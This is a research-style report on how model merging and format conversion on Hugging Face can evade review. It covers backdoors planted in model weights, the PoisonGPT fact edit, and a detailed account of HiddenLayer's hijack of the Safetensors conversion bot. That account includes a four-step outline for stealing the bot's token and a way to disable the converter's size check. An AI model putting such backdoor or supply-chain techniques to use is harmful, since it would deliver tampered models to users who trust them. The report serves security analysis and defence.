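# Model merging and conversion on public hubs: how they can bypass review and introduce vulnerabilities

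## How are merged models made, converted and shared?

Model merging combines existing AI models into a new one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Conversion rewrites a model in another file format or at another numerical precision. Both are routine on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face runs the largest hub. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) retrieved records for 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026 for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*.

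Neither merging nor converting a model requires training, and many people who do it have never been in contact with whoever trained the original. Both raise security questions because the person doing them takes files from strangers and publishes a new file that tests of the originals did not cover.

### What a repository holds

Most models on a hub are derived from a base model, a large network that a company or laboratory has trained at great expense. Other people fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of data to improve its performance on, for example, medical questions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less computation, leaving the base model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter.

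A single layer of a language model may contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 16 instead trains two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. Multiplying the two gives a table the same size as the original. A user can load the adapter beside the base model or add this product to the base's weights, which produces an ordinary full model ready for merging. Adapters were the largest group of derived models that Wei and colleagues counted, at 270,177, compared with 243,502 fine-tuned models.

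Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The weight files take up nearly all the space. The repository also holds a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the layers so that software can rebuild the network, and usually the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The uploader describes the model in a model card, a text page that can also carry tags for the licence, task and parent models.

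Estimates of how many models have a card differ. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than half of models have none. Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, so descriptions tend to become less detailed with each generation.

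On the same site, "merge" can also mean accepting a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository. Accepting one adds or replaces files but involves no arithmetic on weights. From here on, "merge" means only combining weights, and owners "accept" or "reject" pull requests. A pull request can still contain a whole new set of weights, and researchers relied on this when they demonstrated that Hugging Face's conversion bot could be hijacked.

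### The arithmetic of a merge

The usual starting point is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the base model it came from. It records what fine-tuning changed. Many merging methods then fit one formula:

*merged weights = base weights + the sum, over all parents, of (merging coefficient × task vector)*

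The parents are the models being merged, and the merging coefficient sets how much each one contributes. The computation runs separately for every weight. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other. Subtracting the base value from each parent's value gives the task vectors' entries for this weight, 0.4 and −0.2.

**Simple averaging** takes the mean of the parents, (1.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.1. This is equivalent to setting the formula's coefficient to one divided by the number of parents. With two parents the coefficient is 0.5, and 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 1.1.

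**Task arithmetic** adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by a coefficient that the person merging chooses. With a coefficient of 0.3, the weight becomes 1.0 + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.06. Ilharco and colleagues picked the coefficient by trying values on held-out data. With one parent and a coefficient of 1, the formula returns that parent.

**TIES** comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, who wanted to stop parents from cancelling each other out. Its name stands for trim, elect sign and merge:

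1. Trim. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero. Assume that both 0.4 and −0.2 survive.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving changes and keep the sign of the total. Here 0.4 − 0.2 is positive.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that have the elected sign, which leaves 0.4 alone. Multiply by the coefficient and add the result to the base. With a coefficient of 1 the weight becomes 1.4.

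The second step chooses the sign of each weight's change by the total size of the changes in each direction, not by the number of parents. If three parents changed a weight by +0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, the positive sign would win because 0.4 is larger than the combined 0.2. A parent with unusually large changes can therefore overrule several others, which is harmless if all the parents are trustworthy but less so if one is malicious.

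**DARE**, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), prepares task vectors for another method to add up. It sets a random share *p* of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p* to compensate. With half the entries dropped, 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8, and −0.2 becomes either 0 or −0.4. Task arithmetic at 0.3 then yields 1.12, 1.24, 0.88 or 1.00, all equally likely. Their mean is 1.06, the same as without DARE. Any single weight may be far off, but a layer sums over thousands of them and the errors largely cancel. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports that a model's internal representations stayed very close to the original (cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer) even when DARE removed 90% of the changes. Skipping the rescaling usually made results worse, and more so as *p* increased.

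Researchers have not agreed on a merging coefficient. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) used 0.3 for task arithmetic, while Yadav and colleagues cite 0.4 as the recommended value. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 1.0 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES, keeping only the top 10% of changes in TIES. Those last two settings give 1.2 and 1.04 for the example weight. Someone who uploads a parent model therefore cannot know how much of their change will survive in another person's merge. This uncertainty is the main obstacle for an attacker who wants to affect a merged model through one of its parents.

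Two other methods are common. SLERP interpolates between the weights of two parent models along an arc instead of a straight line. The passthrough method stacks layers from several models into a deeper one without averaging any weights, a practice its users call "frankenmerging".

Merging mostly fails to produce a working model when the networks are unrelated. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which blending two networks with separate training histories caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Fine-tuned versions of one base, however, share the first and longest part of their training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes them as ending up in the same "basin", a region of weight settings where the error stays low. Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other. They move the weights in mostly unrelated directions, which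 probably explains why they interfere so little with each other.

Merged models lose some accuracy compared with the separate models they combine. Ilharco and colleagues found that merges of two image classifiers kept on average 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight classifiers kept 91.2%. The losses were larger when Yadav and colleagues tested T5-base, a small language model. Separately fine-tuned models scored 82.8 on average, compared with 73.9 for a TIES merge and 65.9 for a simple average of their weights.

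Task vectors can transfer unwanted behavior as well as skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. They intended this as a way to remove unwanted behavior, but the same vector can also be added. Adding it to the original model at full strength reproduces the fine-tuned model, which produced toxic outputs 57% of the time.

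### From recipe to upload

A merge begins with the choice of parent models. The hub offers many, but *MergeBench* (2025) notes that public fine-tuned models vary widely in quality and documentation. Parents need a common base, and the paper notes that even models with the same base can fail to merge because their tokenizers or architectures differ in some detail. Some uploaders publish models only as ingredients for merging. The organisation MergeFuel lists eleven, with a notice that its owner has checked that they run but does not intend anyone to use them without further merging or training.

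The person merging then writes a recipe. The standard tool is MergeKit, an open-source program that Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues presented for the company Arcee AI in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024). It is still in active use. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, lists 7,418 GitHub stars and code changes as recent as October 2026. A MergeKit recipe names the method, the models and the parameters in a short text file written in YAML, a simple format for settings. The coefficients can be the same throughout or vary by layer. Writing a recipe requires no programming, and Goddard and colleagues wanted recipes to be easy to copy, share and alter.

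*LLMTailor* (2026) describes how MergeKit loads the source models, matches their tables of weights by name and applies the chosen rule. Because MergeKit holds only the tables it currently needs in memory, it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. It saves the new model in a folder. According to a copy of the MergeKit manual on GitHub, the user then logs in to Hugging Face with an access token that has write permission and uploads the folder. An access token is a string of characters that lets software act on behalf of an account. None of these steps requires the user to test the new model.

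The other way is to use a Space, an application that a user or organisation runs on Hugging Face's servers. A Space is also a repository, but it holds program code instead of weights. The Space for MergeKit is Arcee AI's *mergekit-gui*, whose main program was a file of about 12 kilobytes when seven people had contributed to the project. According to Goddard and colleagues, the user uploads a recipe or picks a ready-made one, enters a Hugging Face token, names the repository for the new model, and clicks a button. The Space then merges the models on a powerful graphics processor and saves the result to that repository. This is convenient, but the user gives a credential to a program that other people can change.

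The organisation mergekit-community collects models that people have made this way. A typical one is *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, whose name combines the tool, the method and seven apparently random letters. An account called MergeKitBot uploaded it. The repository takes up 16.1 gigabytes, or roughly eight billion weights at two bytes each. It includes the recipe, a 433-byte text file, and a model card of just over a kilobyte.

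### Why people merge, and how many do

The obvious reason to merge models is to avoid the cost of training. Training one model on several tasks requires the data for all of them and the hardware to process it, while merging requires only the finished weights. The Interconnects newsletter article *model merging* calls the technique "especially useful to the GPU poor", meaning people without access to many graphics processors. It traces the technique's popularity to users of the image generator Stable Diffusion who blended versions of it to get a style they liked.

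Running an averaged model also takes only as much compute as running one of its parents, whereas an ensemble has to run several models and combine their answers, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards, according to the same survey.

A merged model sometimes outperforms both of the models it was made from. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the general chat version of Llama 2, which has the same base. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Meditron scored 24.1, the chat model 35.5, and their SLERP merge 36.9. The result depended on the merging method, since merging the same two models with DARE and TIES scored only 27.6 on that test and did worse than Meditron alone on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

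The most recent hub-wide count found for this report is by Wei and colleagues, who counted 14,455 merged models as of February 2026. This is about 0.6% of all records and 2% of the models they could place in a family tree. Laufer and colleagues had also found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of derivation. Merged models can still cluster around popular bases. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

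The figure of 14,455 is uncertain and probably too low, because it depends on what uploaders choose to declare. Fewer than 30% of models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues, and an undeclared merge looks like any other model.

The study also has some error in the other direction. Wei and colleagues give Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as an example of a merge, and its parents include an image encoder and a language model. Those two have different architectures, so nobody can have averaged their weights, and the model must join them as separate parts. The study's category counts also add up to about 29,000 more than the number of models in the network, so the categories overlap.

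Users have argued about which models should be labeled as merges. Hugging Face's leaderboard required authors to add the tag "merge" to the model cards of their merged models. In a discussion about the leaderboard, one participant asked why SOLAR-10.7B did not have the tag. SOLAR's makers had stacked layers from existing weights and then trained the result further.

Merged models are few but can still be influential. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models scored 30% higher than their unmerged siblings on a measure of how often people download a model's descendants, though they caution that merging may not be the cause. Merging was also about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, even though it originated with Stable Diffusion, an image model. This may be because image merges are hosted on other sites, or on Hugging Face without a merge tag.

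### Conversion and file formats

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, and the format of the file that stores them matters a great deal for security. For years, PyTorch, the most widely used software library for neural networks, saved models by default in pickle, a general format for storing Python objects.

A pickle file contains a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. One kind of instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it. Legitimate files use these instructions to reconstruct tables of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the machine while the file is loading, before the model is used. Recent versions of PyTorch limit by default which functions a weight file may call, but older versions and other tools may not.

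Safetensors removes the problem because its files contain no instructions to carry out. Each file opens with a plain description of each table (its name, number type, shape and position), followed by the raw numbers. Hugging Face developed the format in 2022, and according to Laufer and colleagues it replaced pickle as the default in 2023. That left many older models to convert.

Converting a model from pickle to Safetensors leaves its weights unchanged unless someone also changes their precision. The converter has to read the pickle file first, and if it uses the ordinary loading function, it runs any code the file contains. A public conversion service that loads files this way will therefore run code from anyone.

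GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It packs the weights, the tokenizer and the settings into one file. The weights are usually quantised, which means that each is stored with fewer bits, often around four instead of sixteen, and rounded to one of a few permitted values. If those values are 0.1 apart, the 1.06 from task arithmetic above and the 1.1 from simple averaging are both stored as 1.1, so the two different models now have the same value for that weight. The rounding seldom harms ordinary performance much, but the converted model differs slightly from the one people tested.

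Volunteers do much of this work. Wei and colleagues counted 124,908 quantised models, nearly nine times the number of merged models. Their example is a GGUF version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an account named bartowski, which is not involved in developing Qwen. People who download such a file are trusting whoever converted it as well as the original developer.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

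Safetensors protects the computer that loads a model, but it does not protect against harmful behaviour the model has learned, which can be in its numerical weights. The form that matters most for merging is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image or an unusual phrase in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe planting a backdoor either by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by altering the training process. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary quality tests do not reveal the backdoor.

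A backdoor in an image classifier typically forces one wrong answer, such as labeling a speed limit sign as a stop sign. In a chat model, it can make the model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Chen and colleagues call this backdoor unalignment.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If 1,000 images carry the trigger and the model assigns 930 of them to the attacker's chosen class, the rate is 93%. Researchers report it together with the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because people would notice a backdoor that greatly lowered that accuracy.

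Counting successes is simple for a classifier, but for a chat model a person or another program must first decide whether each answer is harmful. Success rates from papers that judge harm differently are hard to compare.

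## What does it mean to say that merging bypasses review?

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) claims that merging "can be exploited to bypass reviews", but does not specify whose reviews it means or how a merge would bypass them. The entry covers what developers take from other people, including software libraries, training data and ready-made models. It is part of a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on large language models. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists many security teams use to decide what to check.

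The only support OWASP gives alongside the claim is that merging is very popular on Hugging Face and that merged models top the site's Open LLM Leaderboard. This suggests that a harmful merge could reach many people, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made one.

Three of the entry's 13 attack scenarios relate to merging or conversion. In one, a compromised supplier provides a malicious LoRA adapter, and someone merges it into a language model on Hugging Face. In another, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and tampers with an adapter intended for models that run on users' devices. In the third, an attacker abuses a merging or conversion service to put malware into a public model.

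OWASP names no incident for either adapter scenario. It calls the third scenario an actual attack and credits the security company HiddenLayer, whose researchers demonstrated it on a conversion service rather than a merging service. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* presented this as a flaw that researchers discovered. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* states that attackers exploited the service but identifies no victim. Only one of the ten references under OWASP's entry has merging in its title, and it is a guide to merging adapters.

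OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Supply chain risks fell from third place to fourth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts. Neither summary mentions merging, but neither reproduces the full entry, so the entry may still contain the sentence about bypassing reviews.

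The new edition is also the first to use recorded incidents. Invicti describes a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a practitioner vote made up the rest. The fall to fourth place is a poor guide to the risk from merging, because vulnerability databases mostly record software faults and would probably not include a merged model that gives harmful answers.

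### Three possible meanings

"Bypassing review" could mean that nobody reviews the merged model because everyone trusts its parent models. A company might test two models thoroughly and assume that the merged model needs no further tests. Evidence for this would have to concern people's habits, and could come from a survey of people who publish merges or from records showing that companies skipped tests on merged models that they required for other models.

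This explanation fits what is known about the tools, since a user can merge and upload a model without ever running it. Users can therefore skip the tests easily, but this does not show how many do. SC Media warns about people merging adapters "without proper review", but a count of how often this happens would be stronger evidence.

A second meaning is that the parents pass a review that the merged model would fail. Laboratory experiments can test this by asking the parents and the merged model the same questions and judging the answers the same way. *Merging Latent Malice*, an entry in the company Promptfoo's database of attacks, describes merging that raised the rate of harmful responses from about 1.9% to as much as 85.4%.

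A merge like that evades only the review of its parent models. Anyone who repeated the tests on the merged model would find the problem, so the attack works only if people skip that step. Laboratory experiments can show how much damage misplaced trust in the parents could do, but not how common that trust is.

The claim could also mean that a change arrives through a trusted service and the repository's owner accepts it without examining it. The change may consist of many gigabytes of numbers, which the owner can't read the way a programmer reads the changed lines in a pull request for ordinary software. OWASP notes that inspecting a model's files without running it offers little assurance. The owner can load the new model and test it, but accepting the file because it came from a familiar bot is much quicker.

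An investigator would first need to show that an outsider can send changes in the service's name, as HiddenLayer did for conversion. Establishing that real attackers have succeeded this way would also require finding a malicious change in a repository's history that its owner accepted.

### What Hugging Face checks

Anyone with a free account can upload a model to Hugging Face and make it public immediately. Staff don't have to approve it first, the way Apple's reviewers must approve an app before it appears in the App Store. Reviewing every model this way would be very expensive because the hub is so large. At ten minutes per model, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need over 200 years to review its more than 2.5 million models.

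Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files for known malware, pickle files that call suspicious functions, and passwords or access tokens left in by mistake. These scans examine the files without prompting the model, so they do not test whether it states falsehoods, complies with harmful requests or contains a backdoor. Hugging Face's rules forbid some kinds of content, and its staff can remove a model after a complaint, but by then other people may have downloaded it.

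A malicious merge can therefore be published on the hub without passing any test of its behaviour. OWASP's entry could suggest otherwise, because it refers to "safety evaluations" by model repositories and to an attack that bypassed Hugging Face's "safety features". The reviews that could stop a harmful merge are mostly done by people outside the hub, such as a company's approval process or a downloader's own tests.

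Reviewers often begin with the model card, where the uploader declares the model's parents. Hugging Face uses this declaration to draw a family tree on the model's page. It does not compare the model's weights with those of the declared parents, although the tree may look verified.

If someone merges a respected medical model with a malicious one and declares only the medical model, the page will show the result as a descendant of the respected model alone. MergeKit's recipe doesn't prevent this, because the uploader can edit or delete it. A missing parent is also a weak warning sign, because most models name none.

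According to OWASP's entry, published models have no strong assurances of provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where a model came from and how it was made. OWASP adds that model cards don't guarantee a model's origin, and that an attacker can take over a supplier's account or create one with a similar name.

### The leaderboard as an informal review

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Unlike a model card, it provided test results that did not come from the uploader. Users submitted models, and Hugging Face ran the same benchmarks on all of them using its own computers, then ranked them by average score. The early benchmarks covered school science, common sense, academic subjects, mathematics and popular misconceptions.

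A high benchmark ranking was one of the few independent signs of quality for someone choosing among thousands of models by strangers. The benchmarks mainly measured ability and did not test whether a model refused harmful requests or whether a hidden trigger changed its behaviour. Even so, it was easy to treat a high ranking as a sign of safety too.

Merging suited this competition because one person could make many merges with little compute, varying the parents and coefficients, and then submit the most promising ones. Some merges did combine their parents' strengths, but others may have owed part of their rank to luck, because the best score out of many attempts tends to overstate how good the model is.

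Suppose twenty merged models each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 8,400 questions. The standard error of each score is then about half a percentage point. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 71% on average, even though all twenty models are equally accurate. The real effect would be smaller, because merges of the same parents tend to get the same questions wrong.

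Parent models can also pass on inflated scores. If a parent model was trained on benchmark questions, it may have memorised some of the answers, and the merged model can inherit them without the person merging knowing. In a deliberate version described by OWASP as a scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a model to do well on safety benchmarks while adding narrow triggers for harmful behaviour, then relies on people's trust in the scores.

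Hugging Face let visitors filter merged models out of its leaderboard. It replaced the benchmarks with harder ones in June 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025. People still merge models, but OWASP's remark that merged models top the leaderboard is now out of date.

### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Mithril Security, a French company, gave an early demonstration that good benchmark scores don't rule out tampering. Its researchers edited GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that made GPT-J. SC Media reports that the edited model passed benchmarks and responded normally in most contexts.

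The researchers used ROME, a method for changing individual facts in a trained model. ROME treats one layer of the network as a store that links a subject, such as a person's name, to what the model has learned about it. It then changes that layer's table of weights to link the subject to a different fact. Like the change from a LoRA adapter, this one is the product of two smaller tables, here a single column and a single row. The change has a strong effect when the layer is processing the chosen subject and usually little effect otherwise, so most other answers stay almost the same.

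Mithril compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language about minority groups, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there was little reason to expect an edit about the Moon landing to affect a test of toxic language.

A more relevant benchmark could easily have missed the edit too. If a general knowledge test has 10,000 questions and one asks who first walked on the Moon, getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. To find the edit, a reviewer would have to read the individual answers or already suspect that this particular fact had been changed.

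PoisonGPT, which OWASP lists as an actual attack that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features, was a demonstration by researchers at Mithril Security on the live site. The file scans had nothing to detect because the edit changed only the model's weights. Mithril had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, as it was developing a product to certify where models came from.

PoisonGPT involved no merging, so it is evidence about the limits of benchmarks, not about merging. But it does suggest one way merging could help an attacker. Mithril borrowed the reputation of a known research group by imitating its name. If a well-regarded user chose a tampered model as a parent and enough of the change survived the merge, that user would publish it under their own name.

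## How could the Safetensors conversion bot be hijacked?

The conversion service in OWASP's third scenario is a Space that Hugging Face runs to convert older models from pickle to Safetensors. In HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), researchers used a malicious pickle file to run their own code on the live service, which also held the access token of an official Hugging Face bot.

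### The service and its bot

A user entered the name of a repository in the Space, which downloaded the PyTorch weights, converted them to Safetensors format and opened a pull request to add the new file to the repository. The Space didn't require a token from the repository's owner. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian et al., 2025) confirms that anyone could request the conversion of any public repository, so owners received pull requests that strangers had triggered.

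Until March 2023, each pull request came from the account of the person who had requested the conversion. Hugging Face then gave the service its own account, SFconvertbot. After that, every pull request carried the official bot's name, no matter who requested the conversion, and the service held a single credential for all of them.

The bot attaches a standard text to its pull requests. The version Hugging Face was using in March 2026 describes the new file as equivalent to the old one but "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it". The safety claim is true of any Safetensors file, but the files are equivalent only if nobody has tampered with the converter.

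### How a model file could take over the service

The converter loaded models with PyTorch's ordinary loading function and did not restrict what the file could do. People who ran the same script on their own computers saw a safety warning and had to confirm before continuing. The hosted version had no such step, but a warning would have helped little there because the person requesting the conversion could be the attacker.

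Hugging Face ran the Space in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the company's servers. HiddenLayer therefore concluded that most of the risk fell on the repositories and their users rather than on Hugging Face. The container gave those repositories and users little protection because everything an attacker needed was inside it. To open pull requests, the Space held SFconvertbot's access token in an environment variable, a setting that any code running in the program can read. It also had a network connection to download and upload models.

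Janus, Bonner and Wickens, in *MALICE IN CHAINS*, a set of conference slides from HiddenLayer, outline how an attacker could combine these weaknesses:

1. Upload a PyTorch model with malicious code in its pickle file.
2. Ask the service to convert it, which runs the code.
3. Have the code read the bot's token and send it to a server the attacker controls.
4. Use the token to open pull requests on other people's repositories in the bot's name.

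The researchers carried out the first two steps on the live service. They tested only the outgoing connection in the third.

### Why the size check gave no protection

HiddenLayer's researchers first ran a copy of the converter on their own machine. They took AlexNet, an older image classifier, and added a command that only printed a short word. The word appeared, so the code had run, but the conversion then failed with an error. The converter compared the sizes of the old and new files and stopped if they differed by more than 1%.

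This check helps catch accidental errors. Both files should hold the same numbers, so a large difference in size suggests that the converter has lost some tables of weights or saved them twice. But an attacker could replace every weight without changing the file's size. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, takes up about 33.6 megabytes at two bytes each, whatever their values.

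HiddenLayer tentatively attributed the error to the added code making the original file too large. This is a little odd because AlexNet has about 61 million weights and takes up more than 200 megabytes, so one short command should add far less than 1% to the file's size.

The researchers considered two ways around the size check. They could use a larger model, so that the added code made up a smaller share of the file, or they could have the code switch the check off. They chose the second because it would work with a PyTorch model of any size. The converter loaded the model first and compared the sizes at the end, so the malicious code ran before the check. A running Python program can replace its own functions, and the researchers' code replaced the size check with a function that never raised an error.

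A stricter check in the same place, such as comparing every weight, would also have failed, because code already running inside the converter could have replaced that check just as easily.

### What worked on the live service

Once the conversion succeeded on their own copy of the converter, the researchers submitted the model to Hugging Face's. SFconvertbot then opened a pull request in their test repository. This was already good evidence that their code had run on the service, because the same kind of file had failed the size check when the code didn't alter that check.

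They next submitted a model whose code made the service contact a web address outside Hugging Face, and the request arrived. This showed that the service would run code from a stranger's model and let that code send data out.

Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) names the researchers as Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz and reports that they used a local version of the converter instead of the live service, which is true only of their first experiment.

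### The test on a replica

The researchers also wanted to know whether one malicious conversion could affect later ones. If the Space started a fresh copy of its program for each request, any change an attacker made would disappear when the request ended.

The researchers tested this on a Space of their own, not on Hugging Face's service. They built it with Gradio, the web framework that the converter used, but it was much simpler and converted nothing. It ran whatever code a visitor entered and had one function that always returned "Hello World!". The researchers replaced that function with one that returned a different word, then reloaded the page and submitted a harmless request. The Space returned the new word, so the program had kept running with the altered function in its memory.

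In the real converter, the obvious target would be the function that writes the Safetensors file. An attacker who replaced it could alter every model that other people converted afterwards, and they would see nothing unusual.

The replica makes persistence plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on the live service. Reloading a page only imitates a second user arriving, and Hugging Face may have restarted its converter more often than the researchers restarted theirs. A restart would have removed the change, which existed only in memory. Janus and colleagues call persistence "possible" on their slides, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

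### What the researchers inferred

HiddenLayer says its researchers did not take the bot's token and stopped investigating once they had confirmed the findings. Several of the consequences they describe are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

Stealing the token would almost certainly have worked. The researchers knew from the source code where the program stored it, and they had already made the program send a request to an outside server. An attacker would only have needed to include the token in that request.

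With the token, an attacker could have opened pull requests on other people's public repositories as SFconvertbot. The bot's name made the token useful, because an owner who would ignore new weights from a stranger might accept them from Hugging Face's own bot, particularly as a security improvement. The token would have added little technical power. Before March 2023, the service had opened the same kind of pull request from ordinary users' accounts, and owners could reject either kind.

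HiddenLayer argues that an attacker could have replaced the converted model with a backdoored version or a different model altogether, though nobody altered any weights in these tests. Control of the converter would make this possible because code that runs before the program saves the file can change the weights it saves. A file with a backdoor added this way would still be a valid Safetensors file.

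To convert a private repository, a user had to give the service their own token, which a hijacked service could have copied. The attacker could then have read all the private models and datasets the user could access. This inference is weaker because it depends on the attacker's code still being in the service when the user arrived, which the researchers had shown only on their replica. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), a press release from the same day, nevertheless warns that anyone who had entered a token was "liable to have had their token stolen". HiddenLayer presented no case of a stolen token.

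OWASP's description of the case as an actual attack is therefore misleading. The researchers ran unauthorised code on a live service, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory result, but the only repository they are known to have changed was their own. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) reports more cautiously that it is "possible to compromise" the service.

HiddenLayer asked whether attackers had compromised the service before the company found the weakness, and no public answer has settled the question. Any evidence would be in the repositories, where owners can look for pull requests they accepted from the bot and compare the converted weights with the originals.

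### How many models were exposed

HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by SFconvertbot, and its press release describes them all as pull requests. That is probably close to correct, because Casey and colleagues later collected 43,596 pull request links from the bot's activity page.

To estimate how many people might be affected, HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot were downloaded 16,342,855 times in total in the previous month. One of them, a Google image model, accounted for 3.8 million of those downloads. Its owners had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected another that would have edited the model's description, which HiddenLayer took as a sign of how much they trusted the bot. The researchers found no sign of tampering in that model.

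These numbers show how far a successful attack could have spread, but they don't count victims. Downloads don't correspond to people, since one automated system can download the same model many times. HiddenLayer also mentions 905 models in connection with the two companies, but this is the total they hosted on the hub, not the number that had accepted changes.

Casey and colleagues found that most developers ignored the bot's pull requests, which weakens HiddenLayer's claim that owners widely accept them "without dispute." HiddenLayer picked the Google and Microsoft models for their high download counts, so they are a poor guide to what owners usually do.

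An ignored pull request could still have done harm. According to the bot's standard message to owners, the demonstration widget on a model's page will run on the new file even if they never accept the pull request. Hugging Face had also built support for the bot's pull requests into Transformers, its widely used library for loading models. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* records the change. If a user requests Safetensors weights and the repository has none, the library looks for an open pull request that contains them and loads the file from there. If there is none, it has the Space convert the model, waits for the new pull request and uses that.

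Transformers also checks whether SFconvertbot opened the pull request, so a stranger cannot supply weights just by copying the title of the bot's pull requests. But an attacker with the bot's token might have passed this check and delivered altered weights to users without the model owner's review. HiddenLayer did not test this route, and the attack it did describe still needed the owner to accept the file.

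### The warning in the 2023 audit

Hugging Face already knew about the weakness. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining the Safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings. The eighth is that the script for converting PyTorch models could run arbitrary code. The report outlines nearly the same attack that HiddenLayer carried out, in which an attacker uploads a malicious model to the hub and its code runs there when the script converts the model.

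They rated the attack as easy but left its severity undetermined, because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on the hub or what protections it had. The service was already busy by then, and Casey and colleagues found a log of 8,333 pull requests from before April 2023. HiddenLayer reports that the Space took its conversion script directly from the Safetensors project.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended a warning in the documentation as a short-term measure. For the long term, they advised Hugging Face to turn on PyTorch's restricted loading mode or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April 2023 the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

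That fix made sense for people converting files on their own computers, who could now stop before loading something suspicious. It didn't protect the hosted service, which kept the same loading function. The warning may even have increased the number of dangerous files sent there. A copy still in the Space's code in March 2026 advises people who don't trust a file to convert it on the hosted Space or another online service, which protects their own computers by moving the risk to a machine that many people share.

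EleutherAI's public announcement of the audit, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, left all this out. It reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This was a fair description of loading Safetensors files, but the announcement didn't mention that the tool for producing those files could run an attacker's code. HiddenLayer demonstrated that it could nearly ten months after the final audit report.

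### What Hugging Face has changed since

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing to give the company time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Neither HiddenLayer nor Security Boulevard quotes a reply, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published a detailed response. Readers have to infer what the company did from its code and the bot's activity.

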